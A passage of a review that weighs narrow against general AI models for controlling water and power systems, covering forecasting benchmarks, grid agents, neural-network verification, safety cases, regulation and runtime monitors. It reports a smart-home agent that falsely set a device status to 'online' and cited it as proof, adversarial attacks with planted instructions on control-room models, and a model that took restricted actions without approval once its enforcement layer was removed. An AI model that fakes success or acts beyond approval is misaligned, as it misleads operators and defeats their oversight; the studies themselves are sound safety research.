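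*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (2026) tested foundation models on Texas demand, including during the storm and the COVID-19 lockdowns. Overall, the best model's errors were 47% lower than those of a forecast that repeats earlier values. That is a weak baseline, so the study can't show whether a foundation model would have beaten a good site-trained one. There still seems to be no fair comparison of the two in a real storm.

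Even comparing models on the records of Uri might mislead. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, point out that foundation models learn from public data that may include the test period, so a model could do well by recalling the storm. Kaljevic and colleagues found none of their three grids in the published lists of training data, but developers do not always publish complete lists. One remedy is to test models on days that haven't happened yet. *EnergyBench* (2026) does this for European grids, comparing foundation models with the grid operators' own forecasts, but that comparison covers only eighteen days, from October 16 to November 2, 2026, a short period in which to observe an emergency.

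Zhao, Xu and Xue propose creating artificial emergencies instead. An engineer would take ordinary records and add, for example, a 40% surge in demand and the loss of three sensors, then gradually worsen both until the forecast fails. This test would suit both narrow and general models, and no model could have memorized the answers.

Unlike these forecasters, a language model has information about why people use more water in a frost, such as that residents leave their taps running. That isn't enough to predict whether demand in a particular town will rise by 10% or 50%. The size of the rise depends on the town's pipes, houses and people, and the best evidence for it is what happened there in the last frost.

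### Language models and the solvers they call

Researchers have tested language models on several grid tasks by asking the model for the answer directly or by letting it use a solver, conventional software that computes the answer from equations. Rojas and colleagues used both methods.

Their one task without a solver was forecasting wind turbine output. They gave three language models 14 days of readings and tried three prompts: a plain one, a detailed one with some physics, and one that added wind speeds for the forecast period. They compared the models with a small recurrent network trained for the task. The table shows the average of two standard error measures, in kilowatts, for turbines that produce at most about 1,500 kilowatts.

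| Forecast length | Specialized network | Best language-model setup | Worst language-model setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 154 | 147 (Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt) | 1,105 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt with wind speeds) |
| 6 hours | 204 | 244 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed prompt) | 740 (GPT-5.4, plain prompt) |
| 48 hours | 316 | 241 (Gemini 3 Flash, prompt with wind speeds) | 1,072 (Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt) |

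The best setups were competitive, but a utility would have to know in advance which one to choose. Gemini with the plain prompt was the best of the nine setups at three hours and the worst at 48. The win at 48 hours likely overstates how well that setup would work in practice, because the added wind speeds came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and a real two-day forecast would have been less accurate. The paper also reports exactly the same errors for a single example forecast as for that winning setup, so the table may rest on very few forecasts.

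The results were far more consistent when the models could use a solver. On 20 days of records from a charging site for electric cars, the solver left 28 kilowatt-hours of requested charging undelivered, the minimum possible under the site's limits. GPT-4o working alone left 209 and also exceeded the site's power limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone left 265. When either model passed the problem to the solver, it matched the solver's result on every measure. Rojas and colleagues say this is unsurprising because the solver did the calculation. The language model turned a request in ordinary English into the right inputs and explained the result, both without error.

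GPT-5.5 also calculated the flows in a power network far more accurately with a simulator than alone. Alone, its average error per line was 3 megawatts in a network with 14 connection points and 99 megawatts in one with 118. With a simulator, its error was below 0.003 megawatts in both.

A language model repairing a network in trouble has to decide which corrections to try. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o in 39 scenarios, most of them with a fault such as a lost line or an overload. The agent chose a correction, ran the simulator, looked at the remaining problems and tried again. It fully repaired 17 of the 39 networks and reduced the number of violated limits from 497 to 237. GPT-4o repaired three when it had a single attempt and no simulator. The simulator couldn't have chosen the corrections, so some of the agent's success came from the model. But the agent's success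 rate fell from 62% on the smallest network to 23% on the largest, which is still far smaller than a real grid. The study also did not compare the agent with an optimizer designed to find such corrections, which is the comparison a grid operator would most want.

Other recent systems divide the work in a similar way. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect new power plants to a grid, using simulators to compute every result. In 50 test scenarios, the language model extracted all the details of the requests correctly but chose the right tool only 84% of the time. When it chooses the wrong tool, the simulator's result can be accurate and still not answer the request. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model's role further. For some requests it recognizes, the system skips the model and runs code from a template, so the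 steps always come in the right order.

These systems are evidence that general models can read requests and procedures, but much weaker evidence that general models can work out what a grid will do. The systems' explanations are most useful when they describe a result that a solver has computed. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation that gives testable evidence for a decision from a story that merely justifies it afterwards. An operator can check "the simulator shows 104% load on line 7" much more easily than "I judged the sensor to be unreliable".

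### Smart-home agents in a power cut

The grid tasks above were tidy problems with a clear request. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, November 2026) tested nine general language models in a messier situation by having them manage a house through a blackout. The house ran on Home Assistant, a widely used program for controlling household devices, but the devices and the blackout were simulated.

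Each agent had three jobs. Before the blackout, it had to store as much energy as it could in an electric car's battery. During the blackout, it had to keep critical devices such as medical equipment running without draining the battery. Afterwards, it had to return every device to its earlier state, although some came back switched off, wrongly set or unreachable. The researchers tested nine models on 15 versions of the scenario, with three warning times and two prompts, for a total of 810 runs.

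With the original prompt, the best agents were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fixed 96% of the faults, and Qwen3.8-27B, which fixed 94%. GPT-5-nano fixed only 20%. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough to run on a home computer when the internet is down. The table shows how four of the models did after each warning time.

| Model | Four hours' warning | One hour's warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 93% | 93% |
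| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67% | 42% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18% | 8% | 33% |

Despite its title, the study doesn't measure how much an agent's behavior varies when it faces an identical situation several times. The 15 versions differed in the battery's starting charge, the faults and the time devices took to reconnect, so some variation in the results is expected. The table contains an indirect hint about consistency, because the same 15 sets of faults seem to have followed each warning time. An agent's ability to reset a water heater, for example, shouldn't depend on how much notice it had of the blackout. The two best models' results were nearly the same across warning times, while gpt-oss-120b's went from 67% to 42% and back up to 59%. Some of this may be due to chance or to what the agent did before the blackout.

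Changing the prompt had clearer effects. With a prompt improved by an automatic method, Qwen3.8-27B left 28% in the car's battery instead of 20%, but the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%. A utility that improved its prompt for one purpose could make a model worse at something more important without changing the model's parameters.

In several failures, the model had the right information but did not use it. With four hours' warning, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the car should be charged, then did nothing because it wrongly concluded that it had no tool for this. With the improved prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly followed a rule against charging the car during the blackout, but kept following it after the power returned. The smaller gpt-oss-20b switched off a refrigerator the system had labeled critical.

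In the most worrying case, a television plug would not reconnect. GPT-5-mini sent a message that set the plug's status to "online", then cited that status as proof that the plug was working. As in the July 2026 incidents, nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. At a pumping station, a false "online" status for a level sensor would mislead the operators and every other program that relies on it. A controller that can only start and stop pumps could not send such a message.

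### Why control needs the same answer every time

A controller has to be right repeatedly, and Rojas and colleagues recommend measuring this with pass^k, the share of scenarios in which an agent produces an acceptable result in all of *k* independent attempts.

Suppose that two pump controllers each succeed in 95% of test runs. The first always fails in the same 5% of scenarios and always succeeds in the rest. The second has a 5% chance of failing in any scenario. With ten attempts at each scenario, their scores are very different:

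- first controller: pass^10 = 95%
- second controller: pass^10 = 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Engineers can find the scenarios where the first controller is weak and have the fallback take over in them. They can't do this for the second controller, because its failures aren't limited to particular scenarios. It may pass a test of the frozen sensor in October and fail in the same situation in January. Operators will also find it harder to work with, since they can't learn when to distrust it.

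Engineers can reduce the variation by making a language model always pick the most likely token, rather than picking partly at random as it normally does. This helps only when the input is exactly the same, which is rare in a plant. The time changes, or a technician words a note differently, and the wind forecasts showed how much a different prompt can matter. A narrow controller also responds to small changes in its inputs, but those inputs are a dozen sensor readings instead of pages of text, so engineers have far fewer kinds of change to test.

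General models are also limited by their speed. In the car-charging test, the agent needed about 30 seconds for a schedule that the solver alone produced in less than one second. The repair agent was slower still, averaging more than 40 tool calls on the largest network. A 30-second delay matters little for a hilltop tank that takes four hours to fill, and planners at CAISO can wait eight minutes for a nightly review. But a pressure surge can burst a pipe within seconds, and protective relays have to act even faster. General models could therefore plausibly diagnose problems that develop slowly, but they are unsuitable for stopping these faster failures.

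### One model for many utilities

The maintenance argument is fairly strong for forecasting. Obermeier and colleagues note that new wind and solar plants often lack the long records a site-trained model needs, and that small installations rarely justify the cost of building one. A foundation model that works reasonably well from the first day helps a utility with two engineers and no data scientist.

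The argument is weaker for agents. A developer can test a language model on millions of conversations without testing it with a particular utility's tools, procedures and alarm names, and the smart-home results show how much such details matter. The utility would need someone to run those tests and repeat them after every update, and it would have little outside help in choosing them. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents for power systems, vehicles, computing centers and communication networks, and in all four they found no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness and no safety guarantees for conditions the designers did not expect.

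Operators that share one model also share its weaknesses. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) exposed four general models to hostile inputs in a simulated nuclear control room. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with a lost safety function, and the models mostly failed in different sessions. Thousands of bespoke models would be harder to maintain, but they would probably not all fail at once.

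### What newer models would change

Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The repair agent used GPT-4o, and Grid-Mind used DeepSeek-V3. The smart-home study tested none of the strongest models now available and used mostly open-weight models, which can run in a house without an internet connection. TimesFM lost a forecasting comparison in 2025, but that is little evidence of how Chronos-2 would perform.

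Newer language models would very likely choose the right tool more often and probably repair larger networks, since the agent in that study often ran out of steps. They can also write and run their own calculations, so comparing a solver with a language model that works from the prompt alone is increasingly unrealistic. Progress on unaided calculation has been uneven, though, and GPT-5.5 made larger errors than GPT-5.4 on the network with 118 connection points.

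Other limits have little to do with how capable the model is. No model can use past demand and temperature alone to predict which evening a city will turn on its heaters. A utility that keeps its model on site, for security or to keep it running during a blackout, can also only use models that its hardware can run, and these may be much less capable than the best available.

Better models are also harder to test. Engineers can catch a failure in an afternoon if an agent fails in one run out of five, but if it fails in one run out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Those runs also have to include the unusual conditions for which the utility wanted a general model.

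## Whether a narrow model is easier to verify

The last premise of the argument for narrow models is that they are easier to verify. "Verify" can mean three things. Formal verification proves that a network behaves as required for every input in a chosen range. Statistical testing estimates how often the model fails by running it many times. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

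| | Does the model have to be small? | Does it need few inputs? | Does it need a stated task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | It helps, but less than it used to | It helps a lot if the proof has to cover all operating conditions | Yes, to define what to prove |
| Statistical testing | No, though large models cost more to run | No, though few inputs make it easier to cover the possible conditions | Yes, to choose realistic conditions |
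| Safety case | No | No, though open-ended inputs make the argument much harder | Yes |

All three need a stated task, but a utility can state one for a general model too. Narrow models are easier to verify mostly because they have fewer possible inputs.

### Proving something about a network

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test checks a single input, while a proof covers a whole region of inputs. For a proof, an engineer specifies the region and a property that the output must have there. Software then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. If the software shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

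Suppose a tiny network at the pumping station gives each tank level *L*, in meters, an alarm score. It has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

neuron 1 = max(0, *L* − 3)

neuron 2 = max(0, 3 − *L*)

score = neuron 1 + neuron 2

An alarm sounds when the score reaches 1.5. The engineers want to prove that the alarm never sounds while the level is in its normal range of 2 to 4 meters.

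The simplest method passes this range through the network one layer at a time. Since *L* − 3 lies between −1 and 1, neuron 1 lies between 0 and 1, and so does neuron 2. Adding the two ranges gives a score between 0 and 2. That range includes 1.5, so the method can't rule out a false alarm. It hasn't found one either, so the result is "unknown".

The bound is too loose because the method ignores the connection between the neurons. Neuron 1 reaches 1 only at 4 meters and neuron 2 only at 2 meters, so they can't both be 1. One remedy is to split the range at 3 meters. Below 3 meters, neuron 1 is zero and neuron 2 is at most 1. Above 3 meters, neuron 2 is zero and neuron 1 is at most 1. The score therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

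Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line. Between 2 and 4 meters, neuron 1 never rises above (*L* − 2)/2, and neuron 2 never rises above (4 − *L*)/2. These lines add to 1 at every level, which proves the property without splitting. A widely used family of methods called CROWN works this way, and the leading tools combine it with splitting.

Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but it can take extremely long. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them may need up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network. In practice, tools can usually skip nearly all the cases.

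### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues applied their method to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), engineers built the networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each takes five numbers (the distance and angle to another aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds) and selects one of five instructions, such as a strong right turn.

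The team proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this when it is close and on a collision course. This was an ideal case for proof because engineers could write down what the networks should do and the five inputs had known limits.

The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 annual competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so a network that is easy to verify can still be wrong.

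A proof about single outputs also doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each instruction changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) addresses this by combining network verification with a calculation of every position the aircraft could reach, and proves two simplified systems safe. At the pumping station, a proof that the controller always starts the pump when the water is below two meters wouldn't show that the tank never runs dry. The engineers would also need to know how fast the pump fills the tank and how fast customers can empty it.

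### How large a network can engineers verify?

The 2026 competition included much larger networks. The table shows how many questions the best tool settled, by proof or counterexample, in five of the sets.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
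| Set power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Generate images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Recognize 100 kinds of objects | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Factors other than size also affect how hard a model is to verify. The tools did better on the image generators, some of which are very large but have only five inputs, than on the smaller object recognizers, which have thousands. The comparison is rough because the team that set the object-recognition questions left out those that a simple method could answer. That team also built one of the competing tools.

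The questions also differed widely in scope. For object recognition, a typical question is whether the network gives the same answer if every pixel in one picture changes slightly, and a proof applies only to that picture. The aircraft questions covered large ranges of flight conditions. Another set, about safety checks for controllers with two to six inputs, covered every state within the controller's limits, and the best tools settled all 12 of its questions. A utility would want a proof that covers the controller's whole operating envelope, which is much more realistic with a handful of sensor readings than with a camera image.

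Computer memory also limits the size of model that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the parameters of one very wide layer, with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, take up about 4 gigabytes before verification starts. They split the parameters between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% without changing the results. Such engineering will probably keep raising the size limit.

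Language models are harder to verify. They use an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that this makes good bounds harder to compute. The paper also acknowledges that its proofs may have limited practical value for text, because they cover small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and most such changes don't correspond to any other word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but these proofs cover where parts of the model direct their attention, not what the model writes.

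The main difficulty is the number of possible texts, which faster computers won't solve. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a method that only observes a model's answers would have to try every input. Proof becomes practical only if the inputs follow a strict pattern, such as a form with fixed fields. Even then, someone would have to express "gives good advice about this alarm" as a mathematical property, and nobody knows how to do that.

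Verification software can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer; the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to supply proofs that other software can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on a general model. A utility could use a general model to help verify a narrow controller without giving the general model access to the pumps.

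### What researchers have proved for power grids

Grid operators regularly have to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading lines or pushing voltages outside their limits. Solving this problem exactly is slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate the solution. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained such networks for four test grids with 57 to 793 connection points. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons.

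The researchers measured how far each network exceeded the grid's limits in 5,000 test cases. They then used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the violation across every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The table shows the results for generator power in the networks that predict generator settings. Values are in per-unit, a standard reference unit for power.

| Connection points | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training that penalized high ceilings |
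|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

None of these networks broke a limit in testing, but an operator who needs a guarantee can't rely on that. The true worst violation for each network could be anywhere from zero to its ceiling. The verifier had at most five minutes for each search, and a longer search might have lowered the ceilings.

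Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all the operating limits of their large networks, meaning that they computed a ceiling on how far a network could violate each limit. This proves that the network respects the limit only if the ceiling is zero, which they achieved for the lines of the smallest grid. On the largest grid, their training method reduced the ceiling for voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still far too high to run a grid on.

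The competition's power-flow questions produced far more proofs, 62 in all, because they were easier. They covered small changes around a load for which a good solution was known to exist, and the researchers who set them had chosen the tolerances so that a simple search found no violation. Giraud and colleagues likewise found that their ceilings fell when they narrowed the range of loads. Engineers can therefore often get a stronger guarantee by accepting a smaller operating envelope.

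The case for narrow models has an important gap. Formal verification can rule out unexpected behavior within a chosen operating range, but narrow models tend to fail outside it. For example, a proof for loads up to 100% of nominal gives no guarantee when a hard frost pushes demand to 150%.

### How many tests are enough?

Testing works on a model of any size, and engineers don't need to see inside it. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

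3 / *n*

Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a controller fails less than once in a million decisions. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

Functional safety engineers express such targets as safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protection device may fail when the plant needs it. The table combines the limits from Khlaaf and Myers West with the 3/*n* rule.

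| Level | Highest allowed chance of failure | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

If the pressure at a station reaches the trip limit once a month, 3,000 real trials would take 250 years. Engineers therefore rely on simulation, laboratory tests and knowledge of how the device works. For a simple pressure switch, they know how the parts wear out and can calculate much of the failure rate. They have no comparable knowledge of how a neural network fails, so they depend more on trials.

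The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes three million in under six years, but decisions a minute apart on a calm afternoon are nearly the same trial repeated. If one day in 1,000 is abnormal, three million randomly chosen days include about 3,000 abnormal ones, so a perfect record shows only that the failure rate on abnormal days is below one in 1,000.

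The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or inputs, so in principle it applies equally to narrow and general models. In practice, narrow models are usually faster, which matters over millions of trials. Three million trials take 35 days on one computer at one second each, but almost three years at 30 seconds each, the time the car-charging agent needed to produce a schedule. Utilities can shorten this by dividing the trials among many computers. They also have to repeat the trials whenever the model changes, which gives narrow models a second advantage because vendors change general models often.

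Good tests are also easier to choose for a narrow model. Khlaaf and Myers West recommend boundary testing, in which engineers try inputs at the edge of what a system should handle. A pressure sensor has a lowest and a highest reading, and engineers can test both, along with a frozen or missing signal. Maintenance notes have no such limits, so engineers can collect thousands of realistic ones but can't say which are at the edge.

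### Why a safety case needs a defined use

A safety case brings together the proofs, test results and other evidence. For the pumping station, the central claim might be that the controller will not burst the water main while running these two pumps at this site. The engineers would list the ways it could burst the main, explain what prevents each one, and attach the evidence, such as simulation results and inspection records for the trip device.

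Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can make a safety case for a model's "general" safety, because whether an output is dangerous depends on what it controls. The instruction "open the valve" may relieve pressure at one plant and cause a flood at another. The acceptable risk also depends on the use, and somebody has to set it before a safety case can show that the system meets it. They criticize AI companies for applying the term "safety case" to claims that, for example, a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or quantifying the acceptable risk.

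They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. Regulators don't certify vehicles in general, and good results on a set of puzzles would be a poor reason to approve an aircraft. They add that training a model for many tasks gives it more ways to fail, and the safety case has to cover all of them.

This is a strong argument for defining how a model will be used, but it doesn't rule out a general model that a utility limits to one job, such as explaining alarms. The safety case would specify the plant, the operators and the possible harm from a wrong explanation, just as it would for a narrow model.

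Giving a general model a defined job doesn't limit its inputs. If the model reads maintenance notes, the safety case has to cover anything a technician or an intruder might write in one, as well as responses that draw on any of the model's abilities. A narrow classifier that turns twelve sensor readings into one of eight fault codes can still be wrong, but engineers can list every kind of wrong answer it could give and work out the consequences of each.

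A utility could also limit the general model's inputs by letting operators choose from a list of 200 alarms. If the model always gives the same answer to the same choice, engineers can read all 200 answers before installation. But then they might as well store the approved answers in a table and leave out the model. The model becomes useful when several alarms occur together, and 200 alarms make 1.3 million combinations of three. Utilities therefore often install a general model because it can handle a wide range of inputs, and that range makes it hard to verify.

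In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026), of the University of York's assurance center, considers direct control by generative AI potentially extremely dangerous because engineers have hardly any of the assurances about it that they expect for other software in such roles. Alexander wants laboratory research, cross-industry standards, and new methods of safety analysis before anyone attempts it, and expects this to take a long time.

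Alexander also warns about using generative AI to write safety cases. Much of the value of a safety case lies in what engineers learn about the plant while preparing it, and nobody can tell from the finished document whether they learned anything. A utility that had a chatbot write the case for its pump controller might get a convincing document but miss a hazard its own staff would have noticed.

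Neither of these positions calls for narrow models. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute, also concludes that general-purpose models can't yet guarantee the accuracy and consistency that safety-critical work requires. But the remedy it proposes is $1.5 billion of US research over five years into hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

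### What laws, standards and regulators require

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of such a component. A model that only schedules pumps to save money may well fall outside this category.

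Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documentation, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

The Act ties these duties to a system's intended purpose, much as Khlaaf and Myers West would want, but doesn't require the model inside it to be narrow. It does discourage improvised use of general models, because a utility that turns a general system not intended for high-risk work into a safety component takes on the provider's duties.

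Functional safety standards are stricter about AI, whether narrow or general. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic international standard, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is less restrictive, but it is only guidance. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether engineers can show that it is safe using existing standards, only by using additional methods, or not at all. A small controller with proven limits would probably fall into a better class than a language model, but because of the available evidence and not because it has only one task.

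Nuclear regulators have mostly focused on how much a system does by itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategy for AI ranks uses by autonomy, from giving people information to operating without them. In a 2024 joint paper, the US, British and Canadian regulators also consider how serious a failure would be. On both scales, a narrow model that moves control rods deserves more scrutiny than a general one that searches manuals.

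NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, discussed AI in real-time operations in a 2024 white paper, which is not a binding standard. New York's new rule requires utilities to report their use of AI but doesn't specify which kind they should use. The December 2025 joint guidance comes closest to a preference, since it advises against language models for safety decisions, but it doesn't recommend narrow models instead.

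## Combining general models, narrow models and fixed protection

A utility can use narrow and general models together. At one pumping station, a general model could explain alarms, a narrow one could schedule the pumps, and the two-meter and four-meter rule could be the fallback. The trip device would work independently of all three. The harder decision is which of them can send commands to the pumps, and what checks those commands before they arrive.

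### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Path of a command | When the general model runs |
|---|---|---|
| A general model advises | Alarm → general model → operator → SCADA → PLC → pump | During operation |
| A general model helps build a narrow one | Sensors → narrow controller → PLC → pump | Only before installation |
| A narrow controller has a monitor and a fallback | Sensors → narrow controller → monitor → PLC → pump. After a handover: sensors → fallback → PLC → pump | Never |
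| A general model calls verified tools | Operator's request → general model → checking layer → operator's approval → tool → PLC → pump | During operation |

CAISO's outage agents and the nuclear assistant NIVA follow the first arrangement. The model's mistakes can reach the equipment only through a person, so the protection depends on how well that person checks for them. An operator who has accepted 200 good suggestions in a row may approve the next one without reading it carefully, and in a storm the operator may not have time to check.

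In the second arrangement, the general model's work ends before the controller starts. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, propose a similar division of labor for power-system research. In their framework, language models collect evidence, draft models and write scripts; simulators test the results; and experts keep control of safety boundaries and operating decisions. They did not test how well the framework works.

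Meng and colleagues warn that code can run without errors and still solve a different problem from the one intended. Suppose a general model writes the simulator for training a pump controller and leaves out the ten-minute rest the motor needs between starts. The controller may learn to switch the pump on and off rapidly, and it would still pass every test in that simulator. Somebody has to compare the simulator with the real pump, using tests that the same general model didn't write. If the general model also acts as the controller's teacher, the controller may inherit some of the general model's hidden traits.

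### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Runtime assurance means checking a controller while it runs, in addition to testing it beforehand. The best-known version is Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to upgrade control software during production, even if the new software contained errors.

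Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but they can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items, then do an easy check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

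A pump command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the plant afterwards. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses well-understood rules from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

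Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply the design to neural networks in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A safety monitor tracks the system's state and switches from the neural network to a simple safe controller when necessary. To set the switching point, engineers need to know the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can always bring the system back.

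Suppose the tank at the pumping station must never fall below 1 meter. In the heaviest expected demand, the level drops by 0.1 meters an hour even with both pumps running, and this demand lasts at most five hours. The level could therefore fall by half a meter after the fallback takes over, so the fallback has to take over at 1.5 meters or higher. If the monitor checks every ten minutes, and the level can drop another 0.1 meters in that time with the pumps off, the handover has to happen at 1.6 meters. Above that level, the monitor can accept any pumping schedule as long as the tank doesn't overflow.

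Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is to use different thresholds for switching away and switching back. For example, the station could return control to the model only when the level reaches 2.5 meters.

They also ran the neural network and the safe controller in isolated parts of the same chip, and put the safe controller's part in charge of the sensors and motors. The safe controller can therefore still act if the neural network crashes or responds late. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, which are much simpler than a water network.

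Simplex weakens the case for narrow models in one respect, because its protection doesn't depend on what kind of model the monitor supervises. Sha notes that the sorting system would still sort correctly if a person replaced the fast program. Similarly, a station with a good enough monitor and fallback could use a general model as the supervised controller, provided the model responded in time.

The fallback also limits how useful the model can be. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one does. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) explains that the advanced controller's freedom depends on the size of the recoverable region engineers can certify. If they could certify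 the fallback only above 3 meters, the model could use only the top of the tank. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the region by switching between several safe controllers.

A more serious limitation is that Sha and colleagues assume the plant's state is observable. If the level sensor freezes at three meters, the monitor will keep registering a safe level while the tank empties. To catch this, the station needs either a second measurement or a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions.

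### A control-room assistant that calls tools

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, September 2026) describes an assistant for transmission operators that follows the fourth arrangement. The assistant works with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid that uses real measurements. The twin combines conventional solvers with a narrow model that predicts whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line.

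When an operator asks a question, the language model can either request one of nine approved tools or write an answer. Ordinary software between the model and the tools enforces four rules:

- Only approved tools run.
- Each request has a limited number of steps.
- Tools with side effects wait for the operator's approval, which is valid for one use.
- Every number in an answer comes from the tools. The model writes a label such as "F1", and the software fills in the value, unit and time.

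Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models with 12 to 35 billion parameters on 118 tasks, some of which included attacks such as planted instructions. A software layer enforced the rules in all 1,416 runs, taking 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. When the researchers removed this layer from one model, that model carried out restricted actions without approval in all 45 runs that called for them, and only 39% of its answers contained numbers that the data fully supported.

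The rules don't guarantee a correct answer. In the main test of 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of tasks. In one failure, the operator asked for a demand forecast and the assistant retrieved a generation forecast. The operator would have had to notice the error from the label.

The researchers also replaced the language model with a simple program that chose tools by fixed rules. It completed 77% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% for the language model, and broke none of the four rules. Most of its failures were on requests that needed two tools in a row, which it wasn't designed to handle. A utility whose operators mostly ask simple questions might not need a general model.

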